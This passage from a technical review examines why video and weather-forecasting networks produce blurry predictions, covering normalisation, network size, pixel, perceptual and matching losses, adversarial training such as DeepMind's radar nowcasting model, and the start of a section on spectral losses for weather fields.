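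Normalisation mattered much more in *Adversarial Video Generation on Complex Datasets* (2019), which describes a generator trained to fool a second network. Group normalisation did almost as well as batch normalisation, but layer normalisation and no normalisation did significantly worse. Removing just the final batch normalisation layer made training fail completely. Adversarial training is known to be unstable, so this result is more relevant to stabilising training than to reducing blur.

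In the same experiments, early versions normalised over all the frames of all the clips in a batch, which gave the generator an extra way to pass information between frames. The generator came to rely on this and could then produce good samples only with batch statistics. Anyone who adds batch normalisation to a frame predictor should therefore check its forecasts one input at a time, using the fixed running averages.

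### When the average carries information

Normalisation discards information that may matter in a weather map. If three channels have activations (1, 2, 3) at one position and (11, 12, 13) at another, layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The layers that follow then receive identical values for the two positions. The learned offset can't restore the difference, because it is the same for every input.

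RMSNorm, a variant without the subtraction, divides by the root mean square of the channels:

$$\hat z_c = \frac{z_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} z_j^2}},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels. The two positions become (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) and (0.91, 1.00, 1.08), which differ. RMSNorm still loses the overall scale, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) give the same result.

Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared RMSNorm with layer normalisation in *Symmetric Composition of Anisotropic Operators for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Forecasting*. Their network, AnisoCast, turns each ring of latitude into a list of 256 channels and predicts the average weather over days 15 to 28 and days 29 to 42. Replacing every RMSNorm layer with layer normalisation raised the error for both the 500 hPa height and the temperature near the ground. Zhou and colleagues argue that the channel mean may describe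 the background state of the atmosphere, which is useful at such long lead times. Residual links carry activations around most of the normalisation layers but not the first, so layer normalisation there removes the mean of the input features before they reach the main part of the network.

This result concerns accuracy, not blur. The paper's frequency analysis shows that layer normalisation removes the zero-frequency component, but these frequencies are measured across channels, not across the map, so they are unrelated to the size of weather features. The targets are also two-week averages, which contain little fine detail.

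Other work supports the concern about magnitudes. *SynTSBench* (2025) tested forecasters of single time series on artificial patterns, such as pulses, in which the height of the signal carries the information needed to predict it. A transformer did far better with its normalisation layers removed, but the patterns were chosen to expose this weakness, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary data. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) left layer normalisation out of their weather network because absolute magnitudes matter in physics. The comparison of ten weather networks showed that FourCastNet 3 keeps realistic fine detail, but its loss is also different, so the detail can't be attributed to the missing normalisation.

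### Larger networks for robot arms, people and streets

A network that is too small for its task can't reach the conditional mean, however well it is trained. Some of its blur then comes from underfitting, a failure to fit even the training data. In 2019, underfitting became a serious alternative to averaging as an explanation for blur.

Villegas and colleagues tested the effect of network size by widening the layers of the three networks from their skip-connection experiments until memory ran out. The largest needed a whole accelerator chip with 16 GB of memory for each training clip. Only the stochastic network can generate several futures. The table gives the FVD, which is lower for more realistic clips, for the smallest and largest versions of each network. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which human raters found the large or the small version more realistic, and the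 rest were ties.

| Videos | Network | FVD, small | FVD, large | Raters preferring large / small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Convolutional | 281 | 200 | – |
| Robot arm | Deterministic recurrent | 206 | 100 | 90.2% / 9.0% |
| Robot arm | Stochastic recurrent | 190 | 94 | 68.8% / 25.8% |
| People | Convolutional | 1,078 | 1,321 | – |
| People | Deterministic recurrent | 614 | 459 | 98.7% / 1.3% |
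| People | Stochastic recurrent | 682 | 430 | 95.8% / 3.4% |
| Driving | Convolutional | 2,907 | 2,415 | – |
| Driving | Deterministic recurrent | 2,503 | 1,159 | 99.3% / 0.7% |
| Driving | Stochastic recurrent | 2,265 | 1,217 | 99.3% / 0.7% |

Every recurrent network improved with size, and the predicted frames show that part of the improvement was in sharpness. The small stochastic network blurred or lost towels and lane markings as the prediction went on, while the large one kept their edges sharp. The convolutional network improved less with size and got worse on the videos of people, so extra parameters don't make up for an unsuitable design.

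On the driving videos, the large deterministic network had a slightly better FVD than the stochastic one. Villegas and colleagues suggest that the motion of cars is mostly predictable, so a single prediction can do well. The lead is not robust, however, because the test had only 148 clips. On a slightly different test set, the stochastic network had a better FVD than the deterministic one when both received five input frames (1,125 against 1,229), but a worse one when they received ten (1,392 against 1,225). Raters preferred the stochastic network's driving videos by 55% to 45%. For videos of people, they preferred the deterministic network by 63% to 35%, although its FVD was worse.

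The more useful result is that a deterministic network became competitive at all. It still gives only one prediction per input, however large it is, so averaging over possible futures can't explain the blur that disappeared as it grew. The argument also holds for absolute error, which these networks were trained on.

Results were weaker on scores for individual frames, where copying the last frame did best on the videos of people, as the previous section noted. Villegas and colleagues conclude that such scores are unreliable when most of the picture stands still. That is a fair point, but the future of a motionless wall isn't uncertain, so a network that reproduces the wall less accurately than a copy does is making errors that uncertainty can't explain.

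### Underfitting in models that generate several futures

Castrejón, Ballas and Courville (2019), in *Improved Conditional VRNNs for Video Prediction*, argued that underfitting causes blur in latent-variable models. These models draw random numbers, which a decoder turns into one possible future, so each draw can give a different clip. In principle they have no need to average over possible futures, yet their predictions are often blurry. The blur is usually attributed to the pixel-wise error in the loss, but Castrejón and colleagues argued that the decoder was too weak to turn simple random numbers into a detailed frame.

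One study trained models with larger and larger decoders on 64 × 64 pixel videos of a robot arm pushing toys. The loss was the error in the predicted frames plus a penalty on the information that the random numbers carried about the real future.

| ConvLSTM layers in the decoder | Parameters (millions) | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 3,237 | 3,826 |
| 3 | 87 | 1,948 | 2,355 |
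| 6 | 94 | 1,279 | 1,731 |
| 6, with larger memory | 194 | 1,113 | 1,590 |

Training and test loss fell together, as expected if the smaller models were underfitting. The improvement was not proportional to the increase in parameters, however. Going from three ConvLSTM layers to six increased the parameter count by 8% and cut the test loss by 26%, while doubling the parameters after that cut it by only another 8%. The extra layers added memory on the finer grids, up to the full 64 × 64, which preserved detail from earlier frames that would otherwise have been lost.

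Courville and colleagues then gave the model several levels of random numbers, from one set for the whole frame to separate values on a 32 × 32 grid. Three levels lowered the test loss from 1,537 to 1,162, but a fourth raised it to 1,256. The three-level model needed two training techniques together to reach 1,162. With one or neither, its loss was between 1,441 and 1,547, so the extra levels helped little or not at all.

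The FVD improved along with the loss, which doesn't directly measure sharpness. On the robot videos, the FVD was 257 for an earlier model of the same type, 149 for the version with the larger decoder and 143 for the version with three levels of random numbers. On street scenes, it was 1,300, 682 and 568 respectively. The earlier model had mostly repeated the last street frame it saw.

### Sharp frames from memory

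Two years later, *FitVid* (Babaeizadeh, Levine and colleagues, 2021) showed that prediction quality depends on more than the number of parameters. FitVid has 302 million parameters, against 298 million for the largest stochastic network of Villegas and colleagues, but its FVD was much better on driving videos (885 compared with 1,217) and on a large collection of robot videos (63 compared with 123). FitVid uses batch normalisation throughout, but it changes so much else that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

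FitVid, by contrast, overfitted its training data. On the videos of people, its perceptual error on test clips began to rise after about 15,000 training steps, while the error on training clips kept falling. Babaeizadeh and colleagues countered this by randomly cropping and altering the training videos. The same treatment made the older network worse, as one would expect of a network that still underfitted the unaltered videos.

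Even with this treatment, FitVid's sharp predictions of people were partly memorised. Given a few frames of a person it had never seen, it gradually turned them into someone from the training set, with different clothes, and continued with movements much like those in a training clip. The dataset has only five people for training and two for testing. Babaeizadeh and colleagues found the same substitution in pictures from earlier papers, including that of Villegas and colleagues, so some of the improvement from larger networks on those videos may also have come from memorisation. Comparing predictions with the nearest training clips can reveal this problem, which FVD can't detect.

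Clips of 64 × 64 pixels are now far behind the state of the art. But today's photorealistic video comes from generative models, so its sharpness isn't evidence of what increasing size alone would do for a deterministic network.

Weather networks handle far more data than those early video models, but the ones trained on squared error still lose fine-scale power within days. In 2025, Bonev and colleagues still listed excessive smoothing as a common fault of deterministic weather networks. They note that larger networks generally become more skilful only with more training data, and the historical weather record grows by only one year at a time. Training large networks also takes a lot of computing. A single copy of FourCastNet 3 doesn't fit on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, so they split it across four processors in the first stage of training and up to sixteen later. That first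 stage, with 16 forecasts for each example, used 1,024 processors for 78 hours, or about nine GPU-years.

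## Image losses and adversarial training

Skip connections, normalisation and larger networks bring a prediction closer to the conditional mean. Once a network predicts that mean, its frames will only get sharper if the training loss changes. Some alternative losses still compare the predicted frame with the real one, but are more sensitive to edges or more tolerant of small displacements. Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to distinguish predictions from real sequences, and uses its output as a loss.

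### Absolute error

The smallest change is to replace the square with the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

With absolute error, the best prediction is the median of each pixel's possible values, which is often a little sharper than the mean but still blurs. In *Comparing Correspondences*, Geng, Hamilton and Owens (2021) trained the same network with squared and absolute error on three collections of street scenes filmed from cars. Absolute error lowered the perceptual error LPIPS by 12% to 24%. But when people had to pick the generated video out of a pair, they wrongly picked the real one about as often for absolute error (13.5% of the time) as for squared error (13.4%).

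Ravuri and colleagues also trained their baseline U-Net for rain on absolute error. They avoided squared error because it made the predictions more sensitive to faults in the radar data. The U-Net's 90-minute nowcasts had only as much variation as radar maps averaged over 32 km blocks, so absolute error did little to prevent blurring at long lead times.

### Losses that favour heavy rain

Rain maps are mostly dry. In the French radar data that Bakkay, Serrurier and colleagues used in *Precipitaion Nowcasting using Deep Neural Network* (2022), about 98% of the pixels have no rain, so a network can get a low average error by forecasting almost none. A common remedy is to give rainy pixels more weight, and Bakkay and colleagues multiplied the squared error by three wherever the observed map had rain.

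A weight $w(Y)$ that depends on the real value changes the best prediction from the conditional mean to

$$f = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,Y \mid X]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y) \mid X]}.$$

Suppose a pixel has a one-in-four chance of 10 mm of rain and is otherwise dry. Training with plain squared error gives a forecast of 2.5 mm, and a threefold weight on rain raises it to 5 mm. All pixels with the same chance of rain get the same higher value, so the map becomes wetter but stays just as smooth.

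The nowcasting survey by An and colleagues also describes a pooling loss, which takes the maximum of each block of pixels in the predicted and observed maps before computing the absolute error. A shower can therefore move within its block without changing the loss. If the bright dot of the earlier example can land in any pixel of a 2 × 2 block, predicting a full-strength dot in the wrong pixel gives a pooling loss of zero. Predicting all four pixels at full strength also gives zero, so the pooling loss needs to be combined with a pixel loss.

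Structural similarity (SSIM) can serve as a loss too, because it rewards the right contrast. Bakkay and colleagues trained a U-Net to predict six maps at 15-minute intervals and minimised

$$0.84\,(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}_w) + 0.16\,\mathrm{MSE}_w,$$

where the subscript marks the versions weighted towards rain. Weighted SSIM alone produced the heaviest rain, above 5 mm per hour, and put it in the right places in their example. It also had the highest absolute error and covered too little of the map with rain, hence the mixture. They chose the factor 0.84 by trial, and their evidence on blur is a comparison of pictures, without spectra.

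### Gradient difference loss

In a blurred frame, neighbouring pixels differ too little. The gradient difference loss of Mathieu and colleagues penalises this directly by comparing the steps between neighbouring pixels in the two frames:

$$L_{\mathrm{gdl}} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big(\big|\,|\partial_v y| - |\partial_v \hat y|\,\big|^{\alpha} + \big|\,|\partial_h y| - |\partial_h \hat y|\,\big|^{\alpha}\Big).$$

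Here $\partial_v$ is the difference between a pixel and the one above it, and $\partial_h$ is the difference between a pixel and the one to its left. The exponent $\alpha$ was 1 or 2. The formula uses only the absolute values of these differences, so adding a constant to every pixel or swapping light and dark leaves the result unchanged. A pixel loss is therefore needed to constrain the actual values.

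The gradient difference loss works well when the position of an edge is predictable, but it can favour smoothing when the position is uncertain. Suppose that in one row of pixels, a step from dark (0) to light (1) is equally likely to fall at any of ten places. With $\alpha = 1$, a sharp step at one of these places and a gradual ramp across all ten both have an expected loss of 1.8, while a flat row with no step has a loss of 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the ramp has the lowest expected loss at 0.9, compared with 1 for the flat row and 1.8 for the sharp step. The loss can therefore help a network learn predictable edges faster, but it doesn't remove the blur that comes from uncertainty about position.

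### Perceptual feature distance

A perceptual loss compares the internal features of an image classifier for the two frames:

$$L_{\mathrm{feat}} = \sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\,\lVert \phi_\ell(\hat y) - \phi_\ell(y)\rVert.$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the output of the classifier's layer $\ell$ and $\lambda_\ell$ is that layer's weight in the loss. The classifier has learned to recognise objects wherever they appear, so its features change little when an object moves by a pixel or two but a lot when texture disappears. The loss therefore penalises small displacements less than a pixel loss does, and blur more. Geng and colleagues point out that this tolerance covers only a few pixels. When an object's position is uncertain by more than that, the loss again favours an average of the possible outcomes, now over features.

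They added a perceptual loss to absolute error with equal weight. On KITTI, one of the three street collections, LPIPS fell from 0.438 to 0.213, while people mistook the generated video for the real one 14.5% of the time, up from 13.5%. Some of the gain in LPIPS must come from training on a similar measure, because LPIPS is itself a distance between classifier features. For this reason, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used feature distances only for testing in *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction*.

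### Matching pixels before comparing them

Geng and colleagues proposed to remove the displacement before measuring the error. A separate network estimates the optical flow between the predicted and the real frame, meaning the shift that takes each pixel of one to its counterpart in the other. The loss then compares each pixel $p$ with its match $F(p)$:

$$L_{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\ell\big(y_p,\ \hat y_{F(p)}\big),$$

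where $\ell$ can be squared error, absolute error or a perceptual loss. They compute it in both directions, so that an object with no counterpart in the real frame also adds to the loss.

A car that is slightly out of place but otherwise correct matches the real car well, while a smeared car doesn't, because no smooth shift makes a smear sharp. In a test with an artificial scene, a car stopped at a random position within a range of 20% or 30% of the image's width. The image with the lowest expected absolute error was blurred, especially for the wider range. With matching, the best image showed a sharp car in the middle of the range.

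If matching fully undid every displacement, the loss would not train the network to put objects in the right place. Geng and colleagues therefore shorten every estimated shift by 10%. An object 20 pixels out of place is moved back by only 18, and the remaining 2 pixels of error still add to the loss. In their tests, the loss rose steadily with displacement and was lowest at the true position, partly because a misplaced object also uncovers background that has no match.

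The table compares each loss with and without matching. Lower LPIPS is better. The last column shows the share of KITTI trials in which people mistook the generated video for the real one.

| Loss | Matching | LPIPS, KITTI | LPIPS, Cityscapes | LPIPS, Caltech | People fooled, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No | 0.499 | 0.291 | 0.330 | 13.4% |
| Squared error | Yes | 0.403 | 0.212 | 0.249 | 15.2% |
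| Absolute error | No | 0.438 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 13.5% |
| Absolute error | Yes | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 14.3% |
| Absolute + perceptual | No | 0.213 | 0.092 | 0.139 | 14.5% |
| Absolute + perceptual | Yes | 0.191 | 0.090 | 0.141 | 20.2% |

Matching helped most where the frames were blurriest. When added to the perceptual loss, it barely changed LPIPS on Cityscapes and Caltech and slightly lowered SSIM on both, but it gave by far the best result with human viewers on KITTI. Training took 30% to 50% longer because the flow network runs twice per example, but prediction is as fast as before.

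The method depends on the flow network finding a match. This can fail early in training, when the predictions are unlike anything the network was trained on, so when Geng and colleagues combined matching with the perceptual loss, they trained without matching for the first pass through the data. Rain is harder to match because, as Bakkay and colleagues note, optical flow assumes the amount of rain stays the same over time, and a shower that has formed or died away has no counterpart. Matching also produces only one future. The car in the artificial scene could have stopped anywhere in its range, but the prediction always puts it in the middle.

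### Adversarial training

All of these losses compare the prediction with the one future that happened to follow. In adversarial training, a network called the discriminator receives sequences that end either in real frames or in predicted ones, and learns to output a number near 1 for real and near 0 for predicted. The predictor, now called the generator, learns to produce frames that raise this number. Mathieu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply the method to video prediction, used one discriminator $D_k$ for each of four picture sizes $k$:

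$$L_D = -\sum_k \Big[\log D_k(X_k, Y_k) + \log\big(1 - D_k(X_k, G_k(X))\big)\Big],$$

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\sum_k \log D_k\big(X_k, G_k(X)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the real continuation and $G(X)$ the prediction. Training alternates between a step that lowers $L_D$ with the generator fixed and a step that lowers $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with the discriminator fixed. The discriminator always receives the input frames too, so it can easily recognise even a crisp frame as a prediction if the frame doesn't continue the motion.

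One argument for adversarial training is based on an input that two futures, $Y$ and $Y'$, are equally likely to follow. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the two. But the average never occurs in real footage, so the discriminator can easily learn to reject it. Only $Y$ and $Y'$ are hard for it to distinguish from real continuations.

What happens next explains much of the method's later trouble. If real and predicted sequences are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs

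$$D(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ follows in reality and $q(y)$ the probability that the generator produces it. A generator that always produces $Y$ has $q(Y) = 1$, while $p(Y)$ is one half, so $D(Y)$ falls to one third. For $Y'$, which the generator never produces, $D$ is 1. The generator can then lower its loss by switching to $Y'$, after which the discriminator adapts and $Y$ becomes the better choice again. Mathieu and colleagues describe this kind of chase as a cause of instability, and they therefore kept a pixel loss in the mixture:

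$$L = \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}} L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_{\mathrm{gdl}} L_{\mathrm{gdl}}.$$

The adversarial loss had a weight of 0.05 and the others a weight of 1. The pixel loss keeps the prediction near the real frame but also pulls it back towards the blurred average.

### The experiment of Mathieu and colleagues

The generator works from coarse to fine. It first predicts the next frame at 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges this guess and corrects it at 8 × 8, and then repeats the step at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32:

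$$\hat Y_k = u_k(\hat Y_{k-1}) + G'_k\big(X_k,\ u_k(\hat Y_{k-1})\big),$$

where $u_k$ enlarges a frame to size $k$ and $G'_k$ is the network that computes the correction. The coarse levels can follow large movements, which a small convolution on the full grid can't, and no pooling removes detail on the way.

The group trained on 32 × 32 patches from Sports1m, a collection of sports videos, and kept only patches with enough movement. The test clips came from UCF101, a collection of human action videos in which most of the picture stands still. They scored only the moving areas, because copying the last frame is bound to score best on a still background. They obtained the second predicted frame by a rollout. The sharpness score compares the differences between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and real frames, and higher is better for all three scores.

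| Training loss or method | PSNR, frame 1 | SSIM, frame 1 | Sharpness, frame 1 | PSNR, frame 2 | SSIM, frame 2 | Sharpness, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one scale | 26.5 | 0.84 | 24.7 | 22.4 | 0.82 | 24.2 |
| Squared error | 27.6 | 0.86 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 24.2 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 0.88 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 0.83 | 24.3 |
| Absolute + gradient | 29.4 | 0.90 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.84 | 24.4 |
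| Absolute + gradient* | 29.9 | 0.90 | 25.0 | 26.4 | 0.87 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial* | 30.6 | 0.89 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 0.85 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial + gradient* | 31.5 | 0.91 | 25.4 | 28.0 | 0.87 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial + gradient*, tuned on UCF101 | 32.0 | 0.92 | 25.4 | 28.9 | 0.89 | 25.0 |
| Optical flow method | 31.6 | 0.93 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 0.90 | 24.7 |
| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 0.89 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 0.87 | 24.2 |

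Networks with an asterisk had extra training on larger patches of 64 × 64 pixels. The optical flow method estimates how each pixel moved between the past frames and continues that movement, without using a network to predict frames.

Every alternative beat squared error, and the mixture of adversarial and gradient losses beat it by 3.9 decibels on the first frame, or about 59% less squared error. Part of that gain came from the larger patches, which alone added 0.5 decibels on the first frame and 1.5 on the second to the network with the gradient loss. Among the networks with the extra training, the adversarial loss scored 0.7 decibels higher than the gradient loss on the first frame and 0.3 lower on the second. Simple optical flow was slightly ahead of the best mixture until the group trained the mixture further on UCF101.

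Oddly, the network trained on squared error ranked last among the pixel losses on PSNR, which depends only on squared error. Its predictions were evidently far from the conditional mean for these clips, either because training stalled or because training on sports patches prepared it poorly for UCF101. Lee and colleagues later found, as theory predicts, that their models trained on squared error did better on PSNR and SSIM, while those trained on absolute error did better on feature similarity. The table is therefore good evidence that the other losses trained this network better, but weaker evidence about the blur that remains after good training.

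The scores in the sharpness column are also subject to the double penalty, because they compare edges at fixed positions. A copy of the last frame is as sharp as real video, yet it scores 24.6, below the blurred prediction's 24.7.

The group's other tests were less favourable. Over whole pictures, copying scored 30.0 on the first frame, and their best network scored 29.6. When smaller networks predicted eight frames at once, copying beat all of them on the first frame (30.6 against 21.4 for the best) and on the eighth (21.0 against 17.7). The group also tried applying a standard deblurring method to the predictions afterwards. This raised the sharpness scores but lowered the similarity scores, because the sharpened outlines often didn't match the real ones.

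### Why adding noise made no difference

Adversarial networks that generate images usually take random numbers as input, so each draw gives a different picture. Mathieu and colleagues trained their generator with and without this noise, saw no difference, and published the results from training without it. The method works without noise because the input frames already vary from one example to the next.

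The network therefore predicts only one future for each input. When $Y$ and $Y'$ are equally likely, it can at best pick one of them. It is then wrong half the time, and its expected squared error is twice that of the average frame. A viewer sees a sharp picture with no sign that another outcome was just as likely.

Supplying noise doesn't oblige the generator to use it. The discriminator receives one sequence at a time, so it has no direct way to detect that a hundred draws all gave the same result. The pixel loss discourages variety outright. If the predictions vary from draw to draw, their expected squared error is

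$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\hat y] - y)^2\big]$$

for a given input, and any spread among them adds its own variance to the loss. Suppose one future has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and they differ by 1 at some pixel. Drawing futures in these proportions gives an expected error of 0.42, always choosing the likelier one gives 0.30, and the average gives 0.21. Researchers call the tendency to produce only one or a few of the possible results mode collapse.

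### Random codes and a discriminator together

Lee and colleagues set out to get sharp frames and several futures at once. Their generator receives the previous frame and a random code $z$ at each step. During training, an encoder network sees the real next frame and writes a code that helps the generator to reproduce it, so the generator has a reason to use the code. The pixel loss applies only to these informed codes. A second term keeps the encoder's codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, from which the model draws codes at random when the future is unknown. The full loss is

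$$\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} L_{\mathrm{KL}} + L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + L_{\mathrm{GAN}}^{\mathrm{VAE}}.$$

$L_1$ is the absolute error and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty on the codes. The other two terms come from discriminators that receive whole clips, one for clips made with random codes and one for clips made with codes from the encoder. Because the pixel loss is no longer applied to the clips made with random codes, it doesn't push them all towards the same average.

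The group compared this model with two reduced versions, one with only the adversarial part and one with only the encoder and codes. The videos showed a robot arm pushing objects at random and people walking, running or waving. For each method, 25 people gave 1,000 judgments on which of two short clips was generated. If the model were perfect, they would choose wrongly half the time.

On the robot videos, the adversarial version fooled people most often, and the full model came about halfway between it and the version with codes only. But the adversarial version's predictions varied much less. The group showed this by averaging 100 predictions for the same input. An arm that moves differently in each prediction should fade away in the average, but with the adversarial version it stayed visible. The full model's predictions varied nearly as much as those of the version with codes only. On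 the videos of people, the full model was the most convincing, well ahead of the adversarial version, but the future there was fairly predictable, and even a model without random codes gave reasonable results.

*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) describes an earlier model with random codes and no discriminator. On the robot videos, this model had the highest PSNR of all, even though its frames were blurry from the start and people rarely mistook its videos for real ones. The full model also failed in some clips. In one the robot arm vanished, and in another an object smeared away over the later frames.

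### DeepMind's radar model

Ravuri and colleagues at DeepMind applied adversarial training to rain forecasting in 2021. Their generator takes four radar maps covering 20 minutes, plus a grid of random numbers, and outputs 18 maps at five-minute intervals up to 90 minutes ahead. They trained it on about 1.5 million patches of UK radar data, each 256 km on a side, with heavy rain over-represented.

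Two discriminators divide the work. The spatial one receives eight of the 18 maps, chosen at random and reduced to half resolution, and scores each as a picture, which discourages blur. The temporal one receives a full-resolution crop of the whole sequence, including the four input maps, and discourages rain that jumps from one map to the next. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[D(G) + T(X, G)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i w(y_i)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_Z[G_i] - y_i\big|,$$

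where $D$ and $T$ are the outputs of the spatial and temporal discriminators, $G$ is the predicted sequence for random numbers $Z$, and $\lambda$ is 20. The weight $w$ grows with the rain rate up to a cap of 24.

The last term compares the real maps with the average of six predictions instead of with each one, so single predictions can differ and stay sharp as long as their average is right. The loss is still slightly lower when all six are identical. If the possible values are normally distributed, the average of six realistic predictions has about 8% more absolute error than six identical copies of the median. If each prediction were compared separately, the excess would be 41%.

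The group also trained versions without some of these terms. Training with only the discriminators gave nowcasts about as accurate as assuming that the rain stays where it is. Training with only the pixel term gave the best critical success index (correctly forecast rain as a share of all rain forecast or observed), but the maps lacked fine detail and scored much worse on CRPS. Training with all three terms gave good results on every measure, and the power spectrum of the nowcasts followed that of the radar.

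For the study, 56 forecasters from the operations centre of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, compared DeepMind's model with two rival methods. Each forecaster saw 20 sets of nowcasts of medium or heavy rain and ranked the nowcasts in each set by accuracy and value. The rival methods were PySTEPS, which moves the existing rain along and adds random variation, and Axial Attention, a network that estimates the probability of each rain rate separately for every pixel. The methods were unnamed and in shuffled order, but the forecasters could see radar maps of the actual rain. They put DeepMind's model first in 88% of the medium-rain cases and 89% of the heavy-rain cases. In three difficult cases that the chief forecaster chose, the figures were 93%, 76% and 71%.

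The network methods had similar critical success indices, so the forecasters were responding to something that the usual score doesn't measure. In interviews they called Axial Attention "too bland" and said that PySTEPS had position errors and rain that was too heavy. But the ranking didn't include the U-Net, so it doesn't directly measure how much forecasters prefer a sharp nowcast to one blurred by a pixel loss.

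When forecasters preferred a rival, they said the model's heavy rain faded by 90 minutes and that it handled isolated showers badly. Its predictions for the same case also varied too little, less than those of PySTEPS, so the real rain fell outside their range too often. The pixel term in the loss may be one cause, along with the mode collapse common in adversarial training. Training took a week on 16 TPU cores (Google's AI processors), and one nowcast for the whole country took 1.3 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for the U-Net.

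### Invented detail and unstable training

A discriminator rewards realistic detail even when it is in the wrong place. Adversarial training therefore raises the amplitude ratio towards 1 at fine scales but adds no new information, so the coherence stays low and the squared error rises. In long rollouts, Mathieu and colleagues' adversarial network made much sharper frames than the other networks did, and its frames stayed realistic but did not resemble what had really happened. This may be harmless in a video, but a forecaster who sees one such rain map can't tell which showers the network predicted and which it made up, and needs many predictions to find out.

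Adversarial training can also add too much fine detail. Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *IRENE*, trained one recurrent network on Italian radar maps in different ways and compared the results up to two hours ahead. When trained on CRPS, the score for whole ensembles, the network lost more small-scale variation at longer lead times. Adding an adversarial loss prevented this but left too much fine-scale power at long lead times, and a further penalty on the spectrum only partly corrected the excess. This may be partly because training, including the discriminator's, covered only the first hour.

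All their versions had a better CRPS at every lead time than DeepMind's 2021 model, which they ran as published, without training it on Italian data. Beyond 90 minutes, the older model predicted such weak rain that its average did well on absolute error, as faded forecasts often do.

Instability mainly makes work for the developer, who has to keep the generator and discriminator improving at a similar pace and tune a weight for each extra loss. *FarSky* (2026) describes a model that forecasts sunlight from pictures of the sky. One component of the model still uses a discriminator, but it is switched on only after 100,000 training steps to keep training stable.

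### What has replaced them by 2026

Diffusion models and related models have replaced adversarial networks as the standard way to generate sharp frames. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) attributes this change in nowcasting to the instability and mode collapse of adversarial networks. *QWRF-Net* (2026) describes the same shift, from DeepMind's radar model and its successor NowcastNet to diffusion models such as PreDiff and DiffCast, and notes that removing noise step by step can cause a noticeable delay when a forecast is urgent. An adversarial generator needs only one pass, which remains its main advantage.

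Many newer systems still use perceptual and adversarial losses. To save computing, these systems first compress frames with an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode a picture and restore it, and then generate future frames in compressed form. The autoencoder is commonly trained with a mixture of pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. In the FarSky autoencoder, the perceptual loss has a weight of 1, the adversarial loss 0.5 and the error in sunlight 0.1. Training the autoencoder involves no uncertainty about the future, so the adversarial loss is needed only to restore texture that compression removed.

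The rectified flow study argues that both losses can suppress small details that matter for rain warnings, and that an error too small to notice in a photograph can be a substantial change in rainfall. Its decoder is a generative model that needs neither loss. Decoding the same compressed map several times gives slightly different rainfall, varying most where the rain is heaviest. With this decoder, the system had better CRPS and perceptual scores than earlier models on SEVIR, a widely used US storm dataset.

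In global weather forecasting, a discriminator can supply the features for a perceptual loss. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) describes training a discriminator to separate real ERA5 maps from one-step forecasts by Aurora, a large weather network. The discriminator was nearly 100% accurate, so even a single forecast step leaves recognisable traces. Its internal features then replace those of a photograph classifier in a perceptual loss, which is used to fine-tune Aurora for longer rollouts. Because these features come from weather maps, they remove one of the main objections to using perceptual losses outside photography.

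## Spectral losses for weather fields

Adversarial training needs a second network to assess realism, and keeping the two networks in balance takes effort. A loss for weather maps can more simply compare the predicted spectrum with the real one, since real maps have a known amount of power at each scale. For the best-known spectral loss, Subich and colleagues changed one factor in the squared-error formula. After about 26 GPU-days of extra training with this loss, GraphCast's five-day forecasts had roughly as much fine detail as real maps.

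### One factor in the squared error

Squared error over a map is a sum over wavenumbers. For a prediction $x$ and a real map $y$, with power spectrum $P$ and coherence $C$, Subich and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_x(k)}-\sqrt{P_y(k)}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_x(k)\,P_y(k)}\,\big(1-C(k)\big)\Big].$$

The squared bracket is the amplitude error, which is zero when the predicted waves have the right strength. The rest is the coherence error, which is zero when every crest and trough is in the right place. But the coherence error contains the factor $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$, so a network that can't place the waves correctly can reduce this error by predicting weaker waves.

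The adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) replaces that factor with the larger of the two powers:

$$\mathrm{AMSE}(x,y)=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_x(k)}-\sqrt{P_y(k)}\big)^2+2\max\big(P_x(k),P_y(k)\big)\big(1-C(k)\big)\Big].$$

When the predicted waves are too weak, the factor is the power of the real map, which the network can't change, so weakening the waves further only increases the amplitude error. When they are too strong, the factor is their own power, so extra noise increases both terms.

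The table shows one band of wavenumbers in which the real amplitude is 1 and the network reaches a coherence of 0.6.

| Predicted amplitude | Amplitude error | Coherence error, squared | Total, squared | Coherence error, adjusted | Total, adjusted |
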